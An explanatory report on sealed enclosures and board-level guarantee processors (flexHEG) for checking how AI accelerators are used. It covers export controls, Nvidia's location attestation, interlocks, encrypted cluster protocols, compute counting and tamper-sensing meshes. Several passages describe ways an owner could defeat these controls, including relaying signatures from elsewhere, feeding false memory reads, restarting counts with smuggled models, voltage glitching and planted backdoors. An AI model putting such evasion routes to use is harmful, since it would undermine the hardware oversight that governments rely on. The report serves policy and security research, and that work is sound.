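# Sealed enclosures and board-level guarantee processors for AI hardware of different kinds

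## Why anyone would seal AI hardware and check it from the board

AI accelerators are processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Cerebras's wafer-sized engines. Developers need huge numbers of them to train the most capable AI models, and few companies can make them, so governments that want some control over AI tend to start with the hardware. Some researchers propose putting a second, much smaller processor beside the accelerator to observe how the owner uses it, and sealing both in an enclosure that shows or reacts to any attempt to get inside. The smaller one is called a guarantee processor because it would sign claims about the accelerator's use ("this chip took part in no training run above a certain size") or enforce them.

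The guarantee processor is a separate part, so the accelerator's designers don't need to add anything to their own silicon. This is the basis for the claim that the arrangement works for any kind of accelerator. The claim is not obvious, though, because accelerators differ greatly in what surrounds the silicon: the cooling, the cabling, and how many chips work together as one machine.

### From the die to the pod

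The compute die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. A manufacturer mounts one or more dies in a package, usually with stacks of fast memory. The package is what most people picture as "the chip", and it sits on a board that supplies power and connectors. Trays in a rack hold the boards and the ordinary processors that run the operating system. A pod is a group of racks that an operator installs and networks as one unit. Network World's *Nvidia*, a running news page on the company, reports that a Dell server for Nvidia's 2026 Vera Rubin generation fits up to 144 GPUs in a rack, and that Nvidia designed its newest networking platform to connect millions of GPUs.

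Data moves between all these levels, generally more slowly the further out it goes. The fastest traffic runs between die and memory, inside the package. Scale-up links, such as Nvidia's NVLink, join accelerators so closely that software can treat them as one machine, which may be a single tray or a whole rack. Slower scale-out links join those machines into a cluster. Where a sealed enclosure is placed in this hierarchy determines which links cross its boundary. Scale-up links cross the boundary of an enclosure around one board, but they stay inside an enclosure around a rack that works as a single machine, so their traffic may never reach a guarantee processor at the edge.

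### Who wants to check hardware that somebody else owns

The most immediate motive is export control. The United States restricts sales of advanced accelerators to China, and scarcity there makes smuggling profitable. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, a rack of Nvidia's B300 GPUs that sold for about $600,000 internationally in 2026 reportedly fetched $2.8 million in China. A licence records where a rack was supposed to go, but it doesn't show where the rack is now.

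The regulator, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), considers more than where chips are located. Guidance from BIS (2026) restates that companies with headquarters in restricted countries have needed a licence since November 2023 even for chips they install elsewhere. In November 2026 the bureau extended its rules to customers who rent chips without importing them. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that these new rules on remote access also require a licence for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Sometimes the regulator approves exports with conditions. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) describes the approval of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each for a Saudi and an Emirati company, provided both meet "rigorous security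 and reporting requirements". A buyer in that position might welcome a device that produces the reports if it could not get the chips otherwise.

Domestic regulation is a second motive, though so far a more hypothetical one. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), the short memo that introduced the board-level idea, lists rules that a government might want to build into hardware: a cap on the total arithmetic in a training run, a cap on the size of the dataset, compulsory tests of a model while it trains, and a licence that expires. The memo favours hardware over ordinary law because legal penalties come after a violation and are of little use if it has already caused a catastrophe.

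The most demanding reason to seal AI hardware is to let rival states verify each other's restraint. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue that rival powers will not restrain their own AI programmes without credible assurance about the other side's, and that getting it by present methods would mean opening data centres to a competitor. A trusted third party could inspect and report only the conclusion, but they doubt that any exists whom all the major powers would accept. They propose a guarantee processor instead. It would combine detailed records from many chips into one coarse claim, for instance that a model took less than a stated amount of computation to train, and keep the exact figure private. For both sides to trust that claim, both must be able to audit the design, and the enclosure must resist tampering by a state that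 physically possesses it. The system must also work with hardware from both sides. According to figures in Tom's Hardware, Huawei alone is expected to make 1.6 million AI chips in 2026, and an agreement confined to American GPUs would not cover them.

### Attestation, and a key inside the die

The existing tool for checking a distant device is attestation, in which the device signs a statement about its identity and the software it runs. It signs with a private key that never leaves it, and anyone who holds the matching public key can verify the signature. Anyone who copies the private key can impersonate the device, so the key is best kept in the silicon, along with a small amount of fixed logic that takes a fingerprint of the firmware. Engineers call this a hardware root of trust because every later check depends on it and none can test it.

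Nvidia describes one way to check a GPU in its introduction to Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for owners of its data-centre GPUs. A software agent on the owner's server collects measurements from the GPU, signed using certificates on the device that descend from Nvidia's root of trust. The agent sends the signed measurements to an Nvidia verification server, which compares them with reference values that Nvidia produced when it built the firmware and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand.

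Attestation coverage is uneven even within Nvidia's range. Intel, which runs its own verification service, documents attestation for the H100 (Hopper generation) and the B200 (the later Blackwell generation). Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper GPUs but attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100 evidently has the necessary key, so the gap seems to be in the service rather than the chip. The older Ampere generation may lack the key, since Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location* dates the relevant security features to Hopper.

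All of that documentation is about one company. It does not show whether AMD's accelerators, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium, Cerebras's wafers or Huawei's Ascend chips have a comparable key on the die. An inspector who cannot find out has to plan as if the key were missing.

### What Nvidia's location service needs from the chip

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, firms that specialise in renting out AI computing, to use Fleet Intelligence. The company calls it a tool for verifying the location and identity of products for export compliance. Until then use had been voluntary, except that cloud companies in south-east Asia had to enrol if they wanted official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where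 AI GPUs are running worldwide* that a voluntary tool does little against smuggling because a smuggler can decline to install it. Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which is about the number in Tencent's lease with Oracle in south-east Asia alone.

Nvidia's introduction to the service doesn't explain how it measures location. Before the release, TRT World quoted an Nvidia official as saying that the feature would use communication delays between the chip and servers that Nvidia runs. Light in optical fibre covers roughly 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond can be at most about 100 kilometres from the server that queried it. An owner can delay an answer to make the chip look further away than it is, but cannot make it look nearer.

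The timing is useful only if the answer comes from the chip. If the signing key sat in a separate component on the board, a smuggler could leave that component plugged into a computer in Kuala Lumpur, where it would answer every query promptly, and ship the GPU to Shenzhen. With the key in the die, the GPU has to be there to sign, provided the server demands a fresh signature each time rather than accepting a recorded one. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), a Vietnamese account that relays reporting by The Register, describes such an arrangement, in which Nvidia puts a certificate into each data-centre GPU during manufacture and that certificate signs the telemetry, including network delay, sent to the verification server.

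The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, puts the accuracy of such location checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not to reliably tell a data centre in Singapore from one just across the strait. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has given neither a start date for the requirement nor the exact procedure for verifying location in an audit. Nvidia will continue to visit customers' sites. The software only monitors, so Nvidia cannot switch off a GPU that turns up in the wrong country.

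That last limit is deliberate. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips should not have kill switches or backdoors, because either would give attackers a way in (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). China's cybersecurity regulator has nevertheless questioned the company about whether location features could serve as a backdoor. A check that runs through the manufacturer's own server seems unlikely to satisfy a government that distrusts the manufacturer's government.

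Nvidia's service also doesn't match the scope of the export rules, because it checks Nvidia's chips while the rules cover any maker's chips that meet their criteria. In January 2026, BIS moved some sales to China to case-by-case review, for chips with a processing-performance score below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

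### The proposal to check from the board

A guarantee processor on the board could fill this gap. The memo of August 2024 outlined the parts: the small processor, an interlock (a component that all traffic into and out of the accelerator must pass through), sensors to detect intrusion, and a power source that keeps the sensors running in transit. It called for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an interim report from the same month, developed this outline into an engineering proposal. The three-part report of 2025, which ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, commissioned, relaxed parts of the proposal by allowing one enclosure to hold several accelerators and making permanent destruction of the chip after a break-in optional rather than standard.

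The interim report also considers building the guarantee processor into the accelerator's own die. It favors a separate chip because outsiders can audit it more easily than a block inside closed-source silicon, it disrupts the accelerator designers' work less, and it can be used with more than one accelerator. To address backdoors, it proposes open-source firmware and a rule that nothing leaves the device without the owner's review, with no manufacturer's server as an intermediary. It also identifies a "major potential downside" of separate chips, which is that somebody who intercepts accelerators in the supply chain or opens the enclosure may obtain unrestricted accelerators. A footnote suggests pairing the chips cryptographically so that the accelerator will not run without its own guarantee processor. However, this requires security logic on the compute die, which the board-level design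 was meant to avoid.

How much this matters depends on who owns the hardware. A covert adversary is an owner who will cheat only if unlikely to be caught, such as a cloud company that could lose its export licence. An overt adversary will break the seal openly and keep using the hardware. Examples include the buyer of a smuggled $2.8 million rack and a state that has withdrawn from an agreement, though that state may have been a covert adversary shortly before it withdrew.

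Covert and overt adversaries call for different enclosures. A tamper-evident enclosure leaves signs of entry that a later inspection can find. Petrie and colleagues expect it to be simpler and quicker to build than a tamper-responsive one, probably with no battery and no self-destruct mechanism. It may be enough against a covert adversary who expects regular inspections, but it does nothing about an overt adversary, who has no inspector to fear. A tamper-responsive enclosure senses entry as it happens and acts on it, for example by erasing keys. Erasing the keys stops the device from signing false claims afterwards, but it does not stop an accelerator from computing if its die never needed them.

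### Four conditions

"Works for any accelerator" is therefore several claims at once, and a given piece of hardware can satisfy some of them and fail others.

Fit means that the enclosure suits the hardware's size, cooling, cables and repairs. GPUs fail often, so a sealed rack does not fit its hardware if technicians must break the seal to replace each one.

Throughput means that the guarantee processor, with its interlock, keeps up with the traffic. The processor fails this requirement if it can encrypt and inspect data at only a fraction of the speed of the scale-up links, leaving costly accelerators idle.

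Visibility means that what crosses the boundary is enough to check whether the rule was followed. Suppose the rule caps the computation in a training run and the boundary encloses a whole rack. The only traffic passing a processor at the edge may be a dataset going in and a finished model coming out, in which case the processor can't reliably count the arithmetic done in between.

Binding means the die is useless outside the enclosure. It fails if an owner can cut the enclosure open, losing the guarantee processor and its keys, then move the package to an ordinary board and run it as well as before.

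## A guarantee processor on the data path: the flexHEG design

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the technical part of the three-part report for ARIA, gives the fullest account of how a board-level guarantee processor might work. Petrie and Aarne call the complete assembly of accelerator, guarantee processor and enclosure a flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, and set 25 design goals for it. Many of the goals would apply to any new part in a data centre, such as adding little cost, power or delay and fitting standard racks. Others concern security and the owner's privacy. Under goals 24 and 25, which cover hardware independence, the system should work with different types of accelerator, and engineers should be able to add it at short notice. Nobody had built the full system when the paper appeared, and most of the paper's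 numbers are estimates.

### What the processor has to do

The guarantee processor checks the accelerator's work on the spot and signs claims about it. To do this, it needs access to data about the accelerator's workload and a general-purpose core, because the rules will change. It also needs hardware for making and checking signatures, a source of random numbers, a clock that the owner cannot set back, and enough permanent memory for months of logs. It has to withstand physical attack even if somebody gets through the enclosure. One such attack is voltage glitching, in which an attacker disturbs the supply voltage just as a chip checks a signature, so that the check wrongly passes.

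The computing power the processor needs depends on how it checks the accelerator's arithmetic. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it recompute a random sample of results and compare. Nvidia's Blackwell chip divides its work among 192 blocks called streaming multiprocessors, and a processor that can double-check one of them needs about 1/192, or 0.5%, of the chip's computing power. Even a small sample can catch large-scale cheating. If an owner falsifies 1% of results and the processor checks 500 at random, the chance that it misses every false one is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%.

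Half a percent of a modern accelerator's performance is still a lot of computing power. Even for the older H100, it comes to about ten trillion 8-bit operations per second, far beyond open-source security chips such as OpenTitan, which Petrie and Aarne name as a possible starting point. They say a weaker processor could be workable. But a processor fast enough to recheck the accelerator's work is harder to keep simple enough for outsiders to audit, and the paper doesn't settle how to balance speed against simplicity.

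### Where the processor could sit

An H100 moves about 3,000 gigabytes a second between its die and its memory, 900 over NVLink, and 128 over PCIe, the standard connection to the rest of the server and, through it, the wider network. A processor on the data path close to the die can therefore observe more data, but it has to be much faster, and usually only a chip manufacturer can install it.

| Position | What the processor can observe | Can a third party add it to existing hardware? | Main weakness |
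|---|---|---|---|
| Network interface controller | Traffic to and from the scale-out network; accelerator memory, by direct reads | Yes, with the operator's cooperation | Scale-up traffic bypasses it |
| Server control module | Power draw and board status; possibly memory, by direct reads | Yes, it plugs in | Off the data path, so an owner can more easily feed it false readings |
| Spare PCIe slot | Memory, by direct reads | Yes, where a slot is free | Its reads pass through parts that an owner could alter |
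| Memory stack | The model and its intermediate results | No, it needs new memory chips | Current stacks have little or no programmable logic |
| Separate chiplet beside the compute die | Whatever links the designers route through it | No, it needs the accelerator's maker | Little space, and any delay slows the accelerator |

Petrie and Aarne favour the network interface controller (NIC), the component that connects a server to the scale-out network. Current NICs handle up to 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) a second and already contain programmable processors and encryption hardware. Amazon's Nitro system uses them as a security boundary between virtual machines, and Amazon also puts its own NICs into Nvidia's NVL72, a rack that joins 72 Blackwell GPUs by NVLink. So a company other than Nvidia can supply the part. But the operator would have to agree, and large operators have their own network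 protocols and encryption, which would be costly to replace.

In the NVL72, GPUs exchange data over NVLink through switches inside the rack, and the NICs carry only what goes to other racks, so a guarantee processor on the NIC would have no direct access to the NVLink traffic. Petrie and Aarne propose that it also read the accelerator's memory through direct memory access (DMA), which lets one device read another's memory without the host CPU handling each transfer. A processor in a PCIe slot would rely on DMA almost entirely. They acknowledge that these reads travel through several components and that a sophisticated owner may be able to make them return false data. They also acknowledge that Nvidia's confidential computing, a mode that shields the GPU's memory from the rest of the machine, blocks such reads by third-party devices. Unless Nvidia changed this, turning on confidential computing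 would make the GPU harder to check from the board.

Accelerators already contain small processors. Nvidia's GPUs reportedly have 10 to 40 cores for housekeeping, and some of these GPUs run a system processor that can access everything in the GPU. Turning one of these cores into a guarantee processor would take only new firmware, but Nvidia would have to sign it, and the core would sit in the closed silicon that the interim report proposed to avoid. In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025), who originated the concept, explains the separate processor as a convenience, since the first plan was to demonstrate the system with a current Nvidia chip. He says that in a future accelerator the processor could share the compute die.

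### The interlock

A processor that reads memory from outside the data path depends on what other components report. An interlock reduces that dependence because traffic has to pass through it. In the full version, the interlock is the only path by which data and instructions can enter the accelerator, and the guarantee processor can read that traffic, hold it back, or encrypt outgoing data.

The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) gave the example of an interlock that would require instructions to pass through the compliance processor before the accelerator could load them. Petrie and Aarne put more weight on the data that moves between accelerators, because one accelerator examined alone may appear to be doing standard matrix multiplications whatever the larger job is. The exchanges between accelerators show which of them contribute to the same result, and so how large the job is.

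An interlock built from a NIC falls short of the full version. Besides missing the NVLink traffic, it can miss the programs that the server's CPU loads onto the accelerator, because that connection need not pass through the NIC. Designers would have to route the connection through the interlock, or put the CPU inside the enclosure and check its software separately.

Any interlock also has to run as fast as the link it sits on, so manufacturers may have to redesign it when the next generation of accelerators communicates faster. Petrie and Aarne describe an easier version in which separate hardware does the encryption and the guarantee processor only reads a buffer on the path and controls the keys.

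### How sealed devices form a cluster

Data that leaves one enclosure for another crosses cables that the owner controls, so the guarantee processors have to encrypt it and agree on who may read it. Petrie and Aarne combine two sorts of encryption. Public-key encryption, in which anyone can lock a message that only one device can open, is slow and serves to exchange keys. AES-GCM, a fast method in which sender and receiver share a secret key, then protects the data itself and reveals any alteration. The protocol has seven steps:

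1. The operator declares which devices may send data to which, using a unique identifier for each.
2. Each guarantee processor reads the declaration and lists the devices to which it will send.
3. It gets their public keys, either from an outside authority, which can refuse the connection or limit its bandwidth and duration, or from a table on the device.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into its encryption hardware for outgoing data.
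5. It encrypts the session key with the public key of each approved recipient and sends it to them.
6. Each recipient decrypts the session key and can check that it has approval to communicate with the sender.
7. The recipient loads the session key into its hardware for incoming data.

If an outside authority supplies the public keys, it learns the layout of every cluster before the work starts and can refuse any cluster that is too large. If a table on each device is used instead, nobody outside needs to know the layout, and any limit on cluster size has to be part of the device's own rules.

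Each sender uses one session key for all its recipients, since AI workloads often send the same data to many devices at once. Anyone who breaks into one recipient therefore obtains the session keys of every device that sends to it, and can read those devices' messages or forge new ones in their name. As a partial remedy, Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally use their private keys to sign a digest of what they have sent, which would expose forgeries afterwards. In a flexHEG cluster, network switches that add up results in transit would also need guarantee processors, because they must decrypt the numbers to add them.

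### How much work the encryption takes

Petrie and Aarne express the encryption load as a share of an H100's own arithmetic. AES with a 256-bit key runs 14 rounds of about four operations on each byte, which they round to 50. Authentication adds half as much again, for a total of 75 operations per byte. The H100 can perform 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, so:

share of computing power = (bytes per second × 75) / (1.98 × 10^15)

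| Traffic | Gigabytes per second | Encryption operations per second | Share of an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink | 900 | 6.75 × 10^13 | about 3% |
| Memory | 3,000 | 2.25 × 10^14 | about 11% |
| PCIe | 128 | 9.6 × 10^12 | about 0.5% |

The published calculation for PCIe repeats the memory bandwidth, which would give 11% again. The printed result, 0.5%, comes from a bandwidth of 128 gigabytes per second.

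These are order-of-magnitude figures. The H100 reaches 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second only in matrix multiplication, while AES consists mostly of substitutions and bit operations. A GPU therefore could not encrypt its NVLink traffic by giving up 3% of its time. The estimate is more useful as a rough guide to the size and power of dedicated encryption hardware. Such hardware doesn't have to add much delay, because AES-GCM can prepare its cipher stream before the data arrives and then combine the two in a single step.

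*EnclaveX* (2026), a paper on confidential AI computing, describes GPUs and CPUs whose protected modes already encrypt the PCIe traffic between them in hardware, using AES-256-GCM. PCIe traffic is the lightest load in the table, and Petrie and Aarne note that encrypting it on the H100 slows communication. NVLink carries seven times as much data. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, Nvidia had suggested that Blackwell might encrypt NVLink traffic but had published no details.

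If the hardware cannot encrypt everything, the flexHEG design could authenticate only some of the traffic. Sender and receiver share a secret random seed that determines which blocks carry a genuine authentication code. The other blocks carry dummy codes that an attacker cannot tell from genuine ones, and the receiver checks a random subset of the genuine codes. This takes much less computation than encrypting everything, but the data travels unencrypted and small changes often go undetected. If the receiver checks one block in a hundred, a single altered block has a 99% chance of passing. The scheme could still authenticate the most important messages every time, such as those that report how much computation has taken place.

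### Counting the operations behind a model

European and American rules have used the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) in a training run as a proxy for what the resulting model can do. A developer could evade a simple count by describing one large run as several unrelated ones. Petrie and Aarne's method traces the data and counts every operation that could have contributed to a result.

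Each accelerator begins with a power cycle that clears its memory. Its interlock opens a session with a new identifier and a count of zero, then adds the accelerator's operations to the count as they happen. Whenever the interlock sends data, it attaches its full log, which has an entry for each device whose work could have influenced that data. The receiving interlock adds any new entries to its own log. Where both logs have an entry for the same device, it keeps the higher count.

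The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose device A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to device B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, A's log holds 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000.

An entry takes about 28 bytes, so a log of a million devices takes about 30 megabytes. A full record of the computation would be far larger, since 100,000 accelerators, each producing an estimated 10 kilobytes per second, would add a gigabyte to it every second. Petrie and Aarne consider 30 megabytes insignificant next to the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange, but that depends on the size of the messages. The log would add 3% to a one-gigabyte message but would be three times as large as a ten-megabyte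 one. A very large cluster that sends many small messages would probably need intermediate devices to summarise the counts of a whole group, which Petrie and Aarne also suggest.

An owner could defeat the count by bringing in a half-trained model from outside the cluster, disguised as training data, and restarting the count from zero. To prevent this, the interlock logs a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of all data that enters. An auditor can inspect the data and vouch for the hash, or the rule can require proof that the hash has existed for some months. Petrie and Aarne estimate that with a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a delay of three months, an owner would need ten restarts and at least 30 months to reach 10^27. A delay of a few seconds may be enough to hamper parallel runs, because they have to exchange data constantly.

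A count for one model does not show that the owner trained no others. To support that claim, Petrie and colleagues suggest adding up signed receipts for every job in a data centre until they account for its entire capacity. The owner would then have to explain any capacity the receipts do not cover.

### Whether the accelerator can be a black box

The strength of the interlock is that the logs and encrypted messages would look much the same whichever accelerator produced the data. Petrie and Aarne treat the accelerator as a "black box", so the guarantee processor would need to know less about its inner workings and rely on them less. They expect this to speed up adaptation to new accelerators and reduce how much information the designers would have to share.

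The counting method, however, assumes that the interlock has a count of the operations its own accelerator has performed. Petrie and Aarne list several ways to get this count, all of which depend on the particular chip. Performance counters come from the accelerator itself, so using them means trusting the accelerator. Scanning the programs sent to the accelerator works only if it runs them as written. Power draw is harder to falsify without physical changes, but converting watts into operations requires calibration for each type of chip and probably each type of work.

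Recomputing a sample runs into a similar difficulty. The server's CPU or the accelerator reports each operation as it happens, and the guarantee processor reads the inputs and outputs from memory and repeats a few of the calculations. For this it needs the number format and the time when the accelerator overwrites each block of memory. Petrie and Aarne warn that hidden or untrusted state inside the accelerator would make the checks challenging. Their proposed research would start by measuring the timing of these overwrites on several types of accelerator, and presumably somebody would have to repeat the measurements for each new type.

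The paper therefore makes a good case for the black-box approach to communication but does not show that it works for computation. Almost all its worked numbers come from Nvidia hardware, and Petrie and Aarne name integration at short notice as the primary uncertainty. Google's TPUs communicate across a grid of chips, so even less of their traffic might pass through a processor on the NIC than in a cluster of GPUs. An interlock also does not bind the die to its board.

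Mathematical proofs could in principle verify a computation on any hardware. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, a think-tank proposal, calls zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a claim without revealing the data behind it, "egregiously expensive" for AI. The other way to reduce the uncertainty is better security inside the accelerator, and makers differ in how much they provide. According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for defending AI systems against the most capable states, Blackwell relies on a protected CPU to isolate its memory and verify its code, and commercial makers do not design against physical attacks.

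### Backdoors, votes and updates

An owner may fear that the guarantee processor can spy on them or contains a hidden off-switch, while the other party to an agreement may fear that it contains a hidden way around the rules. Dalrymple's requirements are meant to address both fears. No future update may turn the device into a tool for covert surveillance. Its core functions must work behind a data diode, a one-way connection that lets data in but not out. An authority may restrict what the owner computes, but only under policies it has disclosed.

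To make these promises credible, Petrie and Aarne would publish the processor's design and compare it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. They also consider FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture, because a manufacturer that doesn't know what each part of the chip will do has more trouble planting a useful backdoor. Another option is to buy guarantee processors from three manufacturers, run the same instructions on all of them and take a majority vote.

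*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third part of the ARIA report, adapts this idea to two rival blocs. Each bloc supplies one processor, and the device locks if their outputs differ. Neither bloc could use a backdoor in its own processor to get around the rules. But either could disable the accelerator by making its processor disagree, and Petrie and Aarne concede that extra processors may create this risk of sabotage. A majority vote among three processors would still work if one were sabotaged, provided that the blocs could find a third manufacturer they both trusted.

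Updates need similar protection, because anyone who controls the firmware can change what the processor guarantees. The device would hold the public keys of *n* parties and accept new firmware only with valid signatures from at least *k* of them. Minor changes could require fewer signatures than a new set of rules, and an update could change which parties sign the next one. An owner who dislikes a new rule might not install it, so a system that enforces rules would also need operating licences that expire and specify a minimum firmware version. Petrie and colleagues mention renewing licences about every three months. Dalrymple envisages policy updates perhaps every ten minutes, so that authorities could respond to an emergency. A short interval brings new rules into force quickly, but it burdens operators and makes their accelerators dependent on an uninterrupted supply of licences.

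Publishing the design may not be enough to rule out a backdoor, because a deliberate flaw can be hard to spot. Aarne and Petrie cite the suspicion that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They propose that rivals review the design together, or create a new one together, and justify every choice so that an odd one stands out. They acknowledge that this is more convincing for the processor than for the enclosure, because physical security is a less established science than cryptography and less open to formal proof.

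Devices can also be compromised during manufacture, even if the design is sound. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining about one finished device in 1,000. If an attacker slips *n* compromised devices into production and inspectors sample a fraction *p*, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At the suggested rate, that is about 63% for 1,000 compromised devices and 10% for 100, and the examination must still recognise the flaw. Secretly training a large model would take many compromised devices, but stealing a model might take only one, which sampling is unlikely to catch.

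All these precautions address hidden control, but a quorum that can withhold licences openly holds an off-switch, and a state outside the quorum may object to that just as strongly. Petrie and colleagues came to think that Dalrymple's original vision of fully automatic, multilateral enforcement was probably infeasible for early devices, for technical and political reasons. They suggest that the best way to keep its spirit is to use the devices for verification and perhaps voluntary commitments, with no mechanism for forced updates. China's regulator, which has already questioned Nvidia about backdoors, seems more likely to accept that version than one with expiring licences.

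### How soon it could be ready

Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build flexHEG hardware into all leading accelerator designs. According to figures from the research institute Epoch AI, an old generation of accelerators remains useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one launches. Accelerators without the hardware would therefore drop out of frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers start work, or between autumn 2030 and the end of 2034 if they start in January 2027.

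The case for retrofitting rests largely on this delay. Petrie and Aarne think that a third party could deploy a retrofitted system within two to four years if integration proves straightforward, and a basic tamper-evident enclosure within one to three. Retrofitting could also cover hardware in countries that cannot buy Nvidia's newest chips, and would be useful if states suddenly reached an agreement. Petrie and Aarne imagine a census of existing chips, then a recall of some for modification. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on access to AI models, however, expects full flexHEG mechanisms mainly in new chips and partial capabilities at best on existing ones, while older chips run for years with limited guarantees or none. Retrofitting also brings back the supply-chain risk of separate chips.

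Petrie and Aarne sketch a development programme that would cost between $10 million and $100 million. It covers a tamper-evident enclosure, an open-source processor for the NIC, a method of recording what accelerators compute, and software that checks those records against a rule. Their estimates for the separate projects total roughly 50 to 90 person-years, excluding the work of combining the results.

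They wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, because companies were planning huge data centres for 2025 to 2030 and might still be developing AI on the same hardware afterwards. In late 2026 that target looks out of reach. *The Open-Weight Paradox* still described flexHEG as a proposal in April 2026. Petrie and Aarne mention one prototype, which takes high-resolution measurements of an accelerator's power use from outside. A 2025 talk at the Security BSides Las Vegas conference presented tests of a way to destroy a GPU when a sensor detects tampering, using off-the-shelf products. Both are components, and nobody appears to have announced a working guarantee processor on an accelerator's data path, let alone one that works with accelerators from several makers.

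The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) describes a round of grants for projects to demonstrate that the idea is feasible. Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* offers $2 million to $10 million for designs, prototypes and secure enclosures. Longview's money is spread over many kinds of mechanism, and even $10 million would only reach the bottom of the range that Petrie and Aarne give for flexHEG alone.

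Five months after the ARIA report, its co-author Petrie (2025) proposed in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* to place thousands of independent security blocks throughout the accelerator itself, which no third party could retrofit. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* advises organisations that want such features to approach manufacturers during architecture planning, because hardware security takes years to develop and customers cannot influence a design afterwards.

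## How a sealed enclosure detects entry, reacts and lets heat out

The flexHEG design depends on a physical barrier around the guarantee processor's private key. Engineers have built such barriers for decades, mostly for banks. A hardware security module (HSM) is a small computer that stores cryptographic keys, such as those behind card PINs, and uses them in calculations without releasing them. IBM's secure coprocessors, cards that plug into a server, are the best-known example. Petrie and colleagues suggest adapting such enclosures for GPUs. They say the design would have to change because a GPU gives off much more heat, may have more extensive or more delicate connections to the outside, and gets hot enough to alter the calibration of the enclosure's sensors.

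### Inside a bank's security module

The main defence of a high-security HSM is a conductive mesh, a long thin track that zigzags across a film wrapped around the module. A monitoring circuit continually measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance (its ability to hold charge). If a drill cuts the track or presses two parts of it together, the measurement changes and the circuit raises an alarm.

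A mesh detects only intrusion through the wall, so designers add sensors for attacks that leave the wall intact. Petrie and Aarne list sensors for radiation, lasers, voltage glitches, temperature and how fast it changes. Temperature matters partly because chilled memory keeps its contents for a while after the power fails, which gives an attacker time to read it. They would distribute the sensors and let each trigger the response independently, to avoid a single point of failure. A battery keeps everything running when the module is unplugged. When an alarm goes off, the module erases its keys.

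IBM and its competitor Private Machines publish little about how their current devices detect tampering. Petrie and Aarne attribute this to hardware security's common practice of relying partly on secrecy. That practice conflicts with the flexHEG proposal, in which rival states must be able to audit the design.

Entrust's *Physical Security*, the manual for a range of HSMs with less demanding certification, gives more detail. One of them, the nShield Solo XC, is a card set in epoxy resin. It responds to an abnormal temperature or voltage, a weak battery or a failed sensor by erasing its unprotected secrets, entering an error state and flashing a code on a light. The owner then looks for the cause and may restart the module if the cause is harmless. If nobody can find the cause, the owner must destroy the module or return it to Entrust for destruction.

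With the battery removed, the card can respond only when mains power returns, and Entrust warns that a card too damaged to power up would never erase its secrets. Petrie and colleagues propose a stricter rule for AI hardware, under which losing the battery as well as the mains supply triggers the response.

Entrust's nShield Connect is closer in form to AI hardware, since it is a complete box for a server rack. Its lid has a holographic seal and switches that detect opening. Baffles behind the vents stop anyone from pushing a tool through. Technicians can replace the fans or a power supply without setting off the alarm, which would be useful in a data centre, where such parts fail regularly. However, the certified boundary encloses only the card inside the box.

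The owner of an nShield Connect can also turn off tamper detection from a menu. That makes sense when the owner is a bank, because the enclosure protects the bank's own keys from other people. But the owner of a sealed accelerator may be the attacker, so its enclosure can't have such a menu, and nobody can rely on the owner to investigate an alarm honestly.

### What a level 4 certificate covers

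FIPS 140-3 is the American and Canadian government standard for cryptographic modules. Accredited laboratories test each product against one of four levels. Level 2 requires a module to show signs of tampering. Level 3 requires it to erase its secrets when somebody opens a cover. Level 4 requires an envelope that detects penetration from any direction, as well as protection against temperatures and voltages outside the normal range.

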